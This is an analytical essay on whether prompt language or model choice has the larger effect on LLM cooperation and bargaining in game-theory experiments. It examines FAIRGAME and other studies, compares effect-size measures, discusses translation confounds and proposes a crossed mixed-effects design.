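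Cooperation averages 58% across all models and languages. Averaged over the models, the languages differ by only 7 points, from 55% in Arabic to 62% in English, while the models differ by 34 points. Huynh and colleagues also attribute 45.4% of the variation in cooperation to the choice of model, 1.5% to language, and 17.0% to the interaction between the two.

The 1.5% figure covers only the shift that the models share. It is small partly because opposite effects cancel out. For some models, language makes a very large difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 24% of the time in Vietnamese and 57% in Chinese, and GPT-5.4 Nano ranged from 46% in Arabic to 80% in English. Each of these gaps is about as large as the gap between the least and most cooperative models. For Qwen3 235B, the gap between languages was only about 10 points.

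The claim that language matters about as much as the choice of model therefore holds for two of the five models, but not in general. Someone who already uses Claude Haiku 4.5 has as much reason to test it in several languages as to compare it with other models.

### Whether a language has a character of its own

Vietnamese does not affect play in a recognisable way across games and models, although the cultural explanation implies that a language should. It had the second-highest share of Always Defect in the first FAIRGAME games, and contributions to the public good collapsed faster in Vietnamese than in English. Yet it had the lowest share of Always Defect among the small open-weight models, and Llama 4 Maverick incurred its lowest penalties when prompted in Vietnamese. In the latest experiment, Vietnamese was the least cooperative language for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the most cooperative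 for Grok 4.20.

Differences between models cannot explain all of this. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played both the public goods game and the payoff-scaled prisoner's dilemma. Prompts in Vietnamese lowered their contributions in the first game, but in the second, Vietnamese was among the languages that produced the most cooperation at high stakes.

The results in Chinese are no more consistent. With the three larger models of the second version, they leaned towards unconditional strategies. With the small models, about 62% of the labels in Chinese were for conditional strategies, which is close to the figures for English and French.

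Arabic is the best candidate for a language with a consistent effect on play. It had the highest share of Always Defect in the first FAIRGAME games and in both experiments of the second version, and it still has the lowest average cooperation in the latest one. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both cooperated more in Arabic than in any other language. Google makes both models, so something in its training may be responsible.

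A defender of the cultural explanation could reply that companies train their models on different texts, so each model may have absorbed different Vietnamese or Arabic customs. This is possible, but it makes the explanation very hard to test, because it could fit almost any result unless someone examined the training data and predicted the direction of the effect in advance.

A model's behavior is not entirely stable across studies either. GPT-4o had the lowest share of Always Defect among the four models in the first FAIRGAME games (10%) but the highest among the three in the payoff-scaling study (32%). The low-stakes games explain part of this increase, but GPT-4o's share was still about 21% at λ = 10.

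Some of the differences may come from how the models understood the game. In December 2025, Huynh and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, playing in Vietnamese with λ = 0.1, seemed to misjudge the size of the numbers and aim for high penalties instead of low ones. Such a mistake would lower the share of cooperative strategies and so look like a cultural difference.

The latest data contain a similar oddity when all languages are combined. When every penalty in the prompt was 1 or less, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated less with a cooperative personality than with a selfish one. At higher stakes, they cooperated more with the cooperative personality. Qwen3 235B cooperated 7% of the time with a cooperative personality and 80% with a selfish one. Huynh and colleagues think it may have interpreted "cooperative" as cooperating with the interrogators, not with the other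 prisoner.

The latest version no longer draws a conclusion about culture from the differences between languages. That is the right decision, because the results in Vietnamese and Chinese changed from one experiment to the next. The prompt language clearly affects how some models play, but these experiments give little evidence of a Vietnamese or a Chinese way of playing.

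## The case that the choice of model matters more

In the latest FAIRGAME experiment, the choice of model accounted for about thirty times as much of the variation in cooperation as language did, but the experiment covered only five models and one game. Studies that test many more models in a single language provide broader support, as do the same bargaining games that first led Sinha and colleagues to see language as the bigger influence.

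### Twenty-five models in English

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven companies across 38 games and 826,990 decisions. Affonso gave the models the rules, the payoffs and the history of play in an English prompt and asked for a move. The options were named with random pairs of letters, such as J and F, so that a habit of picking one letter would not look like cooperation.

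Ten of the games measure cooperation. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games. The other three involve a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill that diners split equally, and a bar worth visiting only if enough other people stay home.

GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated 1.5% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's large models, cooperated 71.5% of the time. The supplementary tables show that these figures are averages over all ten games, although Affonso presents them as rates for the prisoner's dilemma. The table below lists ten of the 25 models. Its last two columns show how often each model cooperated immediately after its partner cooperated or defected.

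| Model | Cooperation rate (%) | After cooperation (%) | After defection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.3 | 23.0 | 34.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
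| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6, the two extremes, are not quite comparable because they faced different opponents. Sixteen models, most of them cheap, played one another, copies of themselves and fixed rules such as Tit-for-Tat. The other nine, which were larger and more expensive, played only the fixed rules, and only once in each combination. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 56.8% among the sixteen and from 23.0% to 71.5% among the nine. Those gaps, of 55 and 49 points, are still wider than the 34-point gap that was the largest between languages for any one model in the latest FAIRGAME experiment.

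Differences in opponents can't explain most of the gap between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 either. When a partner had just cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated and GPT-5 Nano almost never did. After a defection, the two behaved nearly alike. Swapping one model for another should therefore matter a lot with a cooperative partner and very little with one that always defects.

Smaller gaps in the table are harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's more capable models cooperate more, since Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 32 points more than Claude Haiku 4.5. But in rounds that were followed by another, Claude Opus 4.6's partners cooperated about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's partners. The rates in the table imply that Claude Haiku 4.5 would have cooperated about 14 points more if its partners had cooperated as often as Claude Opus 4.6's did.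 This correction is rough because a model's own play affects how its partners play.

Models also differed in when they stopped cooperating. In the tenth and last round, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth. Affonso thinks Claude Opus 4.6 may treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but acknowledges that it may simply not reason backwards from the last round.

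### Where the models agree

The models played much more alike in games of coordination and competition. Affonso measures the spread between models with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average). The coefficient was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for "strategic depth", a score based on games such as guessing two thirds of the average guess. In auctions and other contests, the models' scores on an index of competitiveness ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38.

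Affonso's explanation is that all the models learned similar mathematics and logic from their training text, and each company then trained in its own attitude to cooperation. This is plausible, but the study compares finished models, so it can't show which training step is responsible. The scores also measure different things on different scales, so a small spread in one can't be strictly compared with a large spread in another. Scores for strategic depth still ranged from 0.54 to 0.90.

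The results suggest that the choice of model matters more in some settings than in others. A company that replaces its bidding agent in an auction may notice little change, while a company that replaces the agent it uses in a long partnership may find that the new agent no longer returns favours.

Cooperation can differ widely even between models from the same company. Among OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. About 60% of the variation in the published rates is between models from the same company, although Affonso calls the company the dominant predictor of cooperation.

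### How other studies found the models to differ

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models differed markedly in how they forgave defections and exploited their partners in repeated games. When given identical instructions about "rationality", some models responded in the opposite way to others.

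If the same English instruction can have opposite effects on two models, as in that last result, a Vietnamese prompt may not move them in the same direction either. The FAIRGAME results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 in Vietnamese fit this pattern.

Za and colleagues also tried to predict how a model would act in held-out scenarios. With only five to ten test scenarios, their method explained about half of the variation on average. The models therefore seem to have some stable habits that carry over from one situation to another.

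In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, alongside fixed rules such as Tit-for-Tat. According to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*, the seven tournaments included more than 30,000 decisions, and the models behaved in clearly different ways.

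Models also differ in how they divide money. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten leading models in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject an offer, and the dictator game, where the other player must accept it. A proposer who worries about rejection should offer more in the ultimatum game, but only five models did. Four models were consistently more generous than human proposers, two were consistently less generous, and the other four varied with the amount at stake.

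### GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as sellers

Sinha and colleagues also measured the effect of language on the models they compared, which none of the comparisons above does. In their buy-sell games, the seller's model made a far larger difference than the language. The table gives the range of average seller advantages for two models, apparently across the three opponents each faced. The last column is the distance between the midpoints of the two ranges.

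| Version and language | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, English | 19.3 to 20.5 | −12.1 to −7.5 | 30 |
| January, Marwadi | 17.0 to 25.6 | −0.8 to 2.1 | 21 |
| Revised, English, as printed | 19.1 to 20.0 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 19 |
| Revised, English, corrected | 19.1 to 20.0 | −8.1 to −6.5 | 27 |
| Revised, Gujarati | 13.3 to 16.5 | −2.0 to −0.4 | 16 |

In English, GPT-4o sold the object for close to the buyer's limit of 60. In the January games, GPT-3.5 Turbo sold the same object for about 28 to 32.5, well below its cost of 40.

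The revised version probably mixes up the roles in its English figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sinha and colleagues write that the model earned 26.5 to 28.1 as a buyer. In January, they gave its buyer advantage as 27.5 to 32.1, which is exactly 20 minus its seller advantage. The two sides' advantages add up to 20 in every deal, so the "buyer" figures are almost certainly what other models earned when they bought from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

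If the same is true of the revised version, GPT-3.5 Turbo's seller advantage in English was −8.1 to −6.5. That would fit the researchers' comment that the model did better as a seller in Gujarati, whereas the printed figures contradict that comment. The printed 0.2 to 0.9 is close to what buyers would have earned when buying from GPT-4o. Readers can check this against the heatmaps in the paper's appendix, which show the buyer and seller advantages for every pair of models.

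Changing the model affected the seller advantage more than changing the language did, in both the printed and the corrected figures. Switching from English to Gujarati lowered GPT-4o's seller advantage by about 5 units. The same switch lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's by about 2 units according to the printed figures, or raised it by about 6 according to the corrected ones. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered the seller advantage by 19 units (printed) or 27 units (corrected) in English, and by 16 in Gujarati.

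The gap between models also exceeds the effect of language even at the least favourable ends of the ranges. The smallest possible gap between the models is 13.7 units, between GPT-4o's worst result in Gujarati and GPT-3.5 Turbo's best. The largest possible language effect is 7.7 units, from GPT-3.5 Turbo's worst corrected result in English to its best in Gujarati.

In the corrected figures, Gujarati made the strong seller weaker and the weak seller stronger. Opposite changes like these help explain why the average across all models rose by only 0.8 units.

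### The January figures

The January paper itself contains evidence against its claim. Changing the language moved the average seller advantage by at most 5.43 units (from English to Marwadi), while changing the seller from GPT-4o to GPT-3.5 Turbo in English moved it by about 30.

The January language effect could be larger than average within a single model. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about 10 units as a seller when the language changed from English to Marwadi, while GPT-4o gained about 1. But even in Marwadi, GPT-4o remained about 21 units ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

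GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak model, was the seller in a quarter of the pairings, so its smaller losses account for roughly 2.6 of the 5.43 units, almost half of the most impressive language effect in the study. This makes the trader stereotype a less convincing explanation, since GPT-4o had presumably learned the stereotype too and hardly changed.

Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' ranking persisted, and wrote that language "attenuates but does not eliminate" differences due to ability. Yet in the conclusion of the same version, they cited the buy-sell game as a case where language shifted outcomes more than the choice of model did.

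Resource exchange would have been a better example of language having a larger effect than the model. In the January games in English, GPT-4o earned between 29.2 and 30.0 units as the first player and GPT-3.5 Turbo earned between 28.5 and 29.2, so the model hardly mattered. When GPT-4o played first against GPT-3.5 Turbo in Hindi, it earned 25.0 units, although that figure comes from only about ten games.

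### Choosing between similar models

Defenders of the language view can reply that including GPT-3.5 Turbo exaggerates the effect of model choice. As a seller, it regularly accepts less than its cost, which is a failure at the task, and Sinha and colleagues note that Bianchi and colleagues had seen the same model fail in several settings. Few companies would consider it for a negotiating agent in late 2026. The size of a model effect depends on which models researchers compare, and this pair differs greatly in ability.

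Replacing one good model with another may change very little. The four large Claude models in Affonso's study all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro differed by less than a percentage point. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) found in *What Do LLMs Want?* that most models favour equal splits in games where one player simply divides money.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that more capable models did not negotiate better. They tended to settle on extreme positions regardless of their bargaining power.

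However, models with similar abilities can still behave differently. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4%, although they are neighbouring versions from one company and faced the same set of fixed rules. Cooperation fell from 56.2% with Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each figure comes from 56 to 90 games, and the margins of error do not overlap in either pair. The reply is therefore more convincing for the bargaining results, where the gap reflects one model's incompetence, than for cooperation.

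Affonso's study alone can't show whether language or model matters more, because the models played in only one language. Affonso also planned to vary the cover story and the personality in the prompt but did not do so on a large scale, so the ranking of models might change with the wording. One figure agrees with the FAIRGAME results, since Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time in Affonso's games and 41% in the English prisoner's dilemmas of Huynh and colleagues. Switching those dilemmas to Vietnamese lowered its cooperation rate to 24%, a drop larger than the difference between any two of the four large Claude models in English.

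## Putting the two effects on one scale

In the latest FAIRGAME experiment, the choice of model explains about 30 times as much variation as language does, but the gap between the most and least cooperative models is only four to five times the gap between the most and least cooperative languages. Both ratios are correct, and they differ because the first uses squared differences and the second uses unsquared ones.

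The claim that language matters more than the model therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a measure. Sinha and colleagues wrote in January that language can shift "outcomes" more than the model does, but they had recorded six outcomes in the ultimatum game alone. In the abstract, they mention the proposer's advantage and the division of the gains, but not how they compared the effect of language with that of the model.

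### Four measures and a small example

Suppose two models play a prisoner's dilemma in two languages and cooperate at these invented rates.

| | English | Vietnamese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Model B | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Average | 65% | 55% | 60% |

The simplest measure is the range of means:

range for language = highest language average − lowest language average

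That gives 10 points for language (65 − 55) and 30 points for the model (75 − 45), so the model effect is three times as large.

Eta squared (η²) is the share of the variance that a factor explains:

η² for language = Σ (language average − overall average)² / Σ (cell − overall average)²

Both sums run over all four cells. Each language average is 5 points away from the overall average of 60, so the top of the fraction is 4 × 25 = 100. The cells are 30, 0, 20 and 10 points away from 60, so the bottom is 900 + 0 + 400 + 100 = 1,400. Language therefore explains 7% of the variance, and the same calculation gives 64% for the model. The model effect now looks nine times as large as the language effect, although the game results are the same.

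The remaining 29% is the language-by-model interaction. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) defines an interaction of this kind as the difference between a cell and the value that the averages predict:

interaction = cell − (model average + language average − overall average)

For model A in English, the interaction is 90 − (75 + 65 − 60) = 10. Model A loses 30 points when the prompt switches from English to Vietnamese, while model B gains 10. For a company that uses model A, that loss is as large as the average gap between the two models, even though language explains only 7% of the variance.

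Strategy shares need another measure, because strategies are categories, not numbers. In the second version of their payoff-scaling paper, Huynh and colleagues coded Always Cooperate as 1, Tit-for-Tat as 2, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as 3 and Always Defect as 4, then ran an analysis of variance. With this coding, a switch from Tit-for-Tat to Win-Stay-Lose-Shift counts as much as a switch from Win-Stay-Lose-Shift to Always Defect, which is hard to justify.

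Total variation distance needs no such coding:

distance = ½ × Σ |share in the first group − share in the second group|

The sum runs over the strategies. The result is the percentage of labels that would have to change to turn one set of shares into the other. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 100 when they have no strategy in common.

It also matters whether a paper reports partial eta squared, which divides the variation due to one factor by that variation plus the unexplained variation, leaving out all other factors. In the latest FAIRGAME data, leaving them out raises the figure for language from 1.5% to about 15% and the figure for the model from 45% to about 84%. Partial eta squared also makes noisy models look insensitive to the prompt. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) reports that Llama's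 outputs varied four to seven times as much as GPT's under comparable conditions. That lowers Llama's partial eta squared even if the prompt changed both models' outputs by the same amount.

### Why two p-values cannot rank two effects

A p-value depends on the number of games as well as on the size of the effect.

Suppose prices in a bargaining game have a standard deviation of 12 units, about the same as in the January buy-sell games. A researcher who plays 2,000 games in each of two languages and finds a gap of 2 units has a statistically significant result, more than five standard errors from zero. If the same researcher plays only 40 games with each of two models and finds a gap of 5 units, that gap is less than two standard errors from zero and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, even though it is larger than the gap between languages.

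With enough data, both effects are usually statistically significant. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability* analysed about 12,000 responses by 12 models to 10 creative prompts. For fluency, which usually means the number of ideas in a response, the prompt and the model both had p-values below 0.001, but the prompt explained 4% of the variance and the model 51%. In the latest FAIRGAME results, language and model also both have p-values below 0.001, despite the thirtyfold difference in the variance they explain.

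To rank the two effects, a researcher needs a margin of error for the difference between them. They can get one by drawing whole games at random from the data, calculating both effects, and repeating this at least a thousand times. If language has the larger effect in nearly every draw, the ranking is unlikely to be due to chance in those games. Huynh and colleagues already resample whole games for their margins of error and have released their transcripts, so others could use the same method to test the ranking.

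### Distances in the earlier strategy tables

The second version of the payoff-scaling paper, which the accepted version has since replaced, gives the strategy shares for each language and each model but not the distances between them, which can be calculated from the shares. For the three larger models, the shares in Arabic were 32% Always Cooperate, 30% Always Defect, 20% Tit-for-Tat and 18% Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. In English they were 28%, 22%, 23% and 27%. The differences are 4, 8, 3 and 9 points, which add up to 24, and the distance is half of that, 12 points.

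| | Farthest two languages | Farthest two models | Average pair of languages | Average pair of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | 12 (Arabic and English) | 13 (Mistral Large and GPT-4o) | 7 | 12 |
| Small open-weight models | 24 (Arabic and Vietnamese) | 21 (Qwen3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B) | 11 | 19 |

Measured by the largest distances, the two effects are nearly equal, with language having a slightly larger effect among the small models. The figures for the larger models come from about 3,800 labels, few enough that chance alone would put two languages 3 or 4 points apart on average, so a difference between 12 and 13 is too small to be meaningful.

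The largest distance also favours language because the experiments included five languages but only three models, and a larger sample is more likely to contain an extreme case. If the effects of language and model followed bell curves with the same spread, the range across five languages would still be about 37% wider on average than the range across three models. Averaging the distance over all pairs removes this advantage, and on that measure the models were farther apart than the languages in both experiments.

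Which effect is larger can also depend on a single language or model. The table shows the range of Always Defect shares in the small-model experiment, first with all languages and models and then without Arabic and Qwen3.

| Shares included | Range across languages | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24 points | 15 points |
| Without Arabic | 8 points | 15 points |
| Without Arabic and Qwen3 | 8 points | 4 points |

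Language has the larger effect in the first and third rows, and the choice of model has the larger effect in the second. These figures are approximate because they come from published averages. The shares for Qwen3, for example, still include its games in Arabic, and an exact recalculation would require data from the individual games.

### The same comparison in the latest data

In the accepted version, Huynh and colleagues published a cooperation rate for every combination of model and language, so readers can calculate several measures from the same games.

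| Measure | Model | Language | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eta squared | 45.4% | 1.5% | 30 |
| Partial eta squared | 84% | 15% | 6 |
| Range of means | 34 points | 8 points | 4 |
| Average range with the other factor held fixed | 42 points | 23 points | 2 |

For the last row, the language figure is the gap between a model's most and least cooperative languages, averaged over the five models. The model figure is the gap between the most and least cooperative models within a language, averaged over the five languages. Shifts in opposite directions can't cancel out here, and the language effect is three times as large as in the row above.

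The model effect is larger on every measure, ranging from twice to thirty times the language effect. A researcher who wants to know whether Arabic makes language models in general less cooperative needs the averages over models. For a company that has already chosen GPT-5.4 Nano, the last row is more relevant, because an opposite shift in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite will not affect its users.

The eta squared figures describe variation among 250 averages, each based on 40 games. Averaging removes most of the randomness in individual games, so both factors would explain a smaller share of the variation from one game to the next.

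Unlike the earlier results, this ranking does not depend on any single language or model. With any one model left out, average cooperation still differs by at least 30 points across the remaining models and by at most 13 across languages. Leaving out any one language does not change the ranking either. But the average language effect depends heavily on GPT-5.4 Nano, and without it average cooperation ranges only from 57% in Arabic to 59% in Chinese.

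A researcher who tested only two of the five models could have reached the opposite conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 235B differ by 2 percentage points in average cooperation, but their combined average ranges from 35% in Vietnamese to 52% in Chinese. With only these two models, language would appear to matter about eight times as much as the choice of model.

### Which languages, which models and which outcome

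The measured language effect depends on how different the chosen languages are, as well as how many there are. Hindi, Punjabi, Gujarati and Marwadi are related, and their speakers share much of their commercial culture. The FAIRGAME languages come from four families. If play depends on what models have learned from text in each language, results should vary less among the Indian languages than among the FAIRGAME ones. Similarly, one weak model can enlarge the model effect, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in the bargaining games.

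The choice of outcome measure can matter even more. In the January ultimatum games, switching from English to Marwadi raised the proposer's earnings by only 0.04 standard deviations but lengthened the negotiations from 2.6 to 3.3 rounds, or about 0.6 standard deviations. An author could argue from the same games that language hardly matters or that it matters a good deal, depending on which outcome they chose.

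Average cooperation rates can also hide differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 235B, the pair with nearly equal averages, are about 27 points apart in their strategy shares. Qwen3 235B made the same choice in all ten rounds in 60% of cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 9%.

In creative tasks, too, the prompt's effect depends on which outcome is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability*, the prompt explained very little of the variation in fluency but much more of the variation in originality. The paper attributes this to the fact that the prompts did not address fluency. By the same reasoning, a researcher can infer little about how language affects prices from how it affects politeness or message length.

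The stakes affect the size of both effects. At the original penalties, average cooperation varied by 10 percentage points across languages and 39 points across models. When Huynh and colleagues multiplied the penalties by 0.01, the gap between languages grew to 26 points, from 38% in Arabic to 64% in French, and the gap between models grew to 52 points. The gap between models was therefore about four times the gap between languages at the original penalties, but only about twice as large at the reduced ones.

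### An experiment that could answer the question

The comparison calls for a crossed design, in which every model plays every type of game in every language. Each language should also have several independently written versions of the instructions. A researcher could then describe the result of a single match as a sum:

result = overall average + model + language + type of game + wording + interactions + chance

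In a mixed-effects model, some of these terms are fixed effects, which describe only the cases tested. Others are random effects, which treat the tested cases as a sample from a larger population and estimate how much that population varies. To generalize beyond the languages and language models tested, a researcher should treat both as random effects, along with the wordings and the types of game. The analysis then gives a standard deviation for each of the four, in the same units as the result, so their sizes can be compared.

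Studies outside strategic games already use parts of this approach. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random but the model as fixed, which suits questions about specific models. It points out that averaging over more wordings reduces the error that wording causes, but adding items does not remove a difference caused by a fixed choice such as the model.

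*Too long; didn't solve* (2026) lets five models differ in their overall failure rate (a random intercept) and in how strongly they respond to longer prompts (a random slope). The random slope corresponds to the language-by-model interaction in a study of languages. The slopes average 0.12 with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so some models may be much more sensitive to length than others. The paper calls this variation minimal because the variance is only 0.006, but variance is the square of the standard deviation, which makes the variation look smaller here.

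The latest FAIRGAME figures allow a rough version of the random-effects calculation. If the five models are treated as a sample, evidence of a language effect shared by all models requires the language averages to differ by more than the language-by-model interaction (the variation between models in how language affects them) would produce alone. They differ by less. The mean square (the sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom) is 0.040 for language and 0.112 for the interaction, so the best estimate of a shared language effect is zero. The mean square for the model is 1.197, more than ten times that of the interaction. The corresponding standard deviations are about 15 points for the model, 10 for the interaction and 0 for language.

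This is consistent with the p-value below 0.001 that Huynh and colleagues report for language. Their test shows that the average of these particular five models differs between languages. The rough calculation estimates whether that difference would extend to other models, and these data give no reason to expect that it would.

Five languages and five models are too few to estimate either standard deviation precisely, however many games each model plays. With five cases drawn from a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Twenty cases would narrow that range to 0.8 to 1.5 times. Adding languages and models is therefore a better use of money than repeating the same games.

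This experiment need not cost much. Huynh and colleagues spent between $3.68 and $67 on each model's 2,000 games. With a single payoff scale, 2,000 games would cover ten languages with five wordings each, using the same four personality pairings and ten repetitions. Testing twenty models at the average price would cost about $430 for each type of game, though larger models and long negotiations would cost more.

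None of the game experiments described so far has all the parts of this design. The latest FAIRGAME experiment comes closest because it tests every combination of model, language and stakes, but it uses one type of game and an ordinary analysis of variance. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that a mixed-effects model would be a more complete analysis. Sinha and colleagues have three types of game and every ordered pairing of their four language models, so they could estimate much of the mixed-effects model from their existing data.

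Both leave out the effect of wording. A researcher can give every model the same game, but an Arabic sentence appears only in the Arabic condition. With one set of instructions per language, no statistical method can separate the effect of Arabic from the effect of that particular Arabic text. Using several wordings per language would help only if each were also run several times. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how sensitive models are to changes in a prompt, does not separate random variation between runs from the prompt's effect in its main analysis, so it treats its estimate of that effect as an upper bound.

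*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) asks each model the same cultural question with 10 random seeds to estimate how much answers vary by chance, and in 30 wordings to estimate sensitivity to the prompt. It then calculates how far apart the models' average answers are. An experimenter could do the same for a game in each language and see whether play differs more between languages than between wordings in the same language.

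## Whether the cause is language or the wording of the prompt

Translating a game into Arabic changes the wording as well as the language. If the models then cooperate less, they may have learned something about strategy from Arabic text, or the translator may have chosen a misleading word. The models may also understand Arabic less well, or reply in a form that the software misreads. If the prompt names the language, as in the bargaining games, the name itself may suggest a character for the model to play.

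### One translation per language

The FAIRGAME experiments use one template per language, so an odd phrase in the Arabic template would affect every Arabic game and no others. Running more games with the same templates would not separate the effect of that phrase from the effect of the language.

Huynh and colleagues acknowledge in the latest version of their payoff-scaling paper that template wording partly confounds their comparison of languages, because wording and language change together and the data cannot fully separate their effects. They treat the five templates as five different stimuli and do not attribute a gap in cooperation between two languages to language alone. This is less of a problem for their results on payoff scale, because the wording within each language stayed the same at all ten scales.

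The researchers were cautious because all five templates list the outcomes as penalties, but the Arabic and Chinese ones then include an instruction to maximise the player's reward. They kept this mismatch so that their games would match the published protocol.

Back-translation should catch an error like this. In the second version of the paper, Huynh and colleagues reported that back-translation had confirmed that the templates were equivalent, and that independent reviewers had checked that every template told players to prefer lower penalties. If these were the same templates, as seems likely, the checks missed a reversed goal in two of the five languages. A back-translator who knew the game may have written what the sentence was supposed to mean instead of translating it literally.

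Back-translation is good at finding missing rules and wrong numbers but often misses differences in tone, since a stiff sentence and a chatty one can both come back as the same plain English. It also hides ambiguity, because when a word has two senses, the back-translator picks the intended one, while a model may pick the other. A better check is to have a native speaker who has never seen the original read the translation and say which outcome is best for the player.

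### When a penalty reads as a reward

The mismatch matters because of the payoffs in this game. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 6 each, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets 10. If a model reads these as rewards, cooperating (2 or 10) gives it more than defecting (0 or 6) whatever the other player does, yet mutual cooperation gives each player only 2 instead of 6. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but with the roles of the two options swapped. A model that misreads the goal would choose Option B to maximize its own payoff, and the researchers would record this as cooperation.

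People can make the same mistake. In their December 2025 paper, Huynh and colleagues described these numbers as payoffs, with 10 as the temptation to defect. They still called Option A defection, although a player who chooses Option A never gets 10.

If a model always misread the Arabic prompt, a true cooperation rate of 80% would appear as 20%. Occasional misreading would move rates toward 50%. The table compares average cooperation, in per cent, in the languages with a consistent goal and in the two with the mismatch. The averages are calculated from the rates that Huynh and colleagues published.

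| | English, French and Vietnamese | Arabic and Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73 | 78 |
| Qwen3 235B | 43 | 44 |
| Grok 4.20 | 79 | 60 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 changed in the direction we would expect if misreading were the cause, Qwen3 235B hardly changed, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite changed in the opposite direction. This is weak evidence, because extreme averages in one set of languages tend to be less extreme in another set by chance alone.

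The mismatch might also explain the earlier finding that, in the second version, the three larger models used more unconditional strategies in Arabic and Chinese than in the other languages. The two languages are unrelated, but their templates share the faulty sentence. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, since the small open-weight models played in Chinese much as they did in English and French. Still, Arabic, the best candidate for a language with a consistent effect on play, is one of the two languages whose templates have the fault.

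The released transcripts can show whether the models misread the goal. A player with the line "You are cooperative" should choose Option B more often than a selfish one if it understands the goal, and less often if it has the goal backwards. If that reversal appears mainly in Arabic and Chinese, misreading is the likely cause. A more direct test would be to correct the two sentences and rerun the games. Repeating both languages at the original penalties would take 80 games per model and cost at most about $3 for each of the five models.

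### Whom a "cooperative" player cooperates with

The personality line is also ambiguous, because a prisoner can cooperate with a partner or with the police. Qwen3 235B appeared to interpret it as cooperating with the police, and Grok 4.20 also cooperated less when given the cooperative personality, at every payoff scale. Each translator had to choose a word for "cooperative", and some words may suggest cooperating with the police more strongly than others.

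An average over both personalities could hide this. If a model cooperates 20% of the time with one personality and 70% with the other, its average is 45% no matter which personality has the higher rate. GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation differed by only about 1 point between the two personalities, averaged over all scales and languages. The personality line may have had no effect, or it may have had opposite effects in different languages that cancelled out.

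A researcher could rule out this explanation by writing "You are cooperative towards the other player", or by leaving out the personality line. Publishing the effect of personality separately for each language would also help, and would require no new data for the existing games.

### Weaker comprehension

Models usually learn from far more English text than Vietnamese or Punjabi text, so they may follow the rules less reliably in Vietnamese and Punjabi. A model that misunderstands the rules might choose almost at random, copy its previous move or misjudge which numbers are good. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seemed to pursue high penalties in Vietnamese, may be an example.

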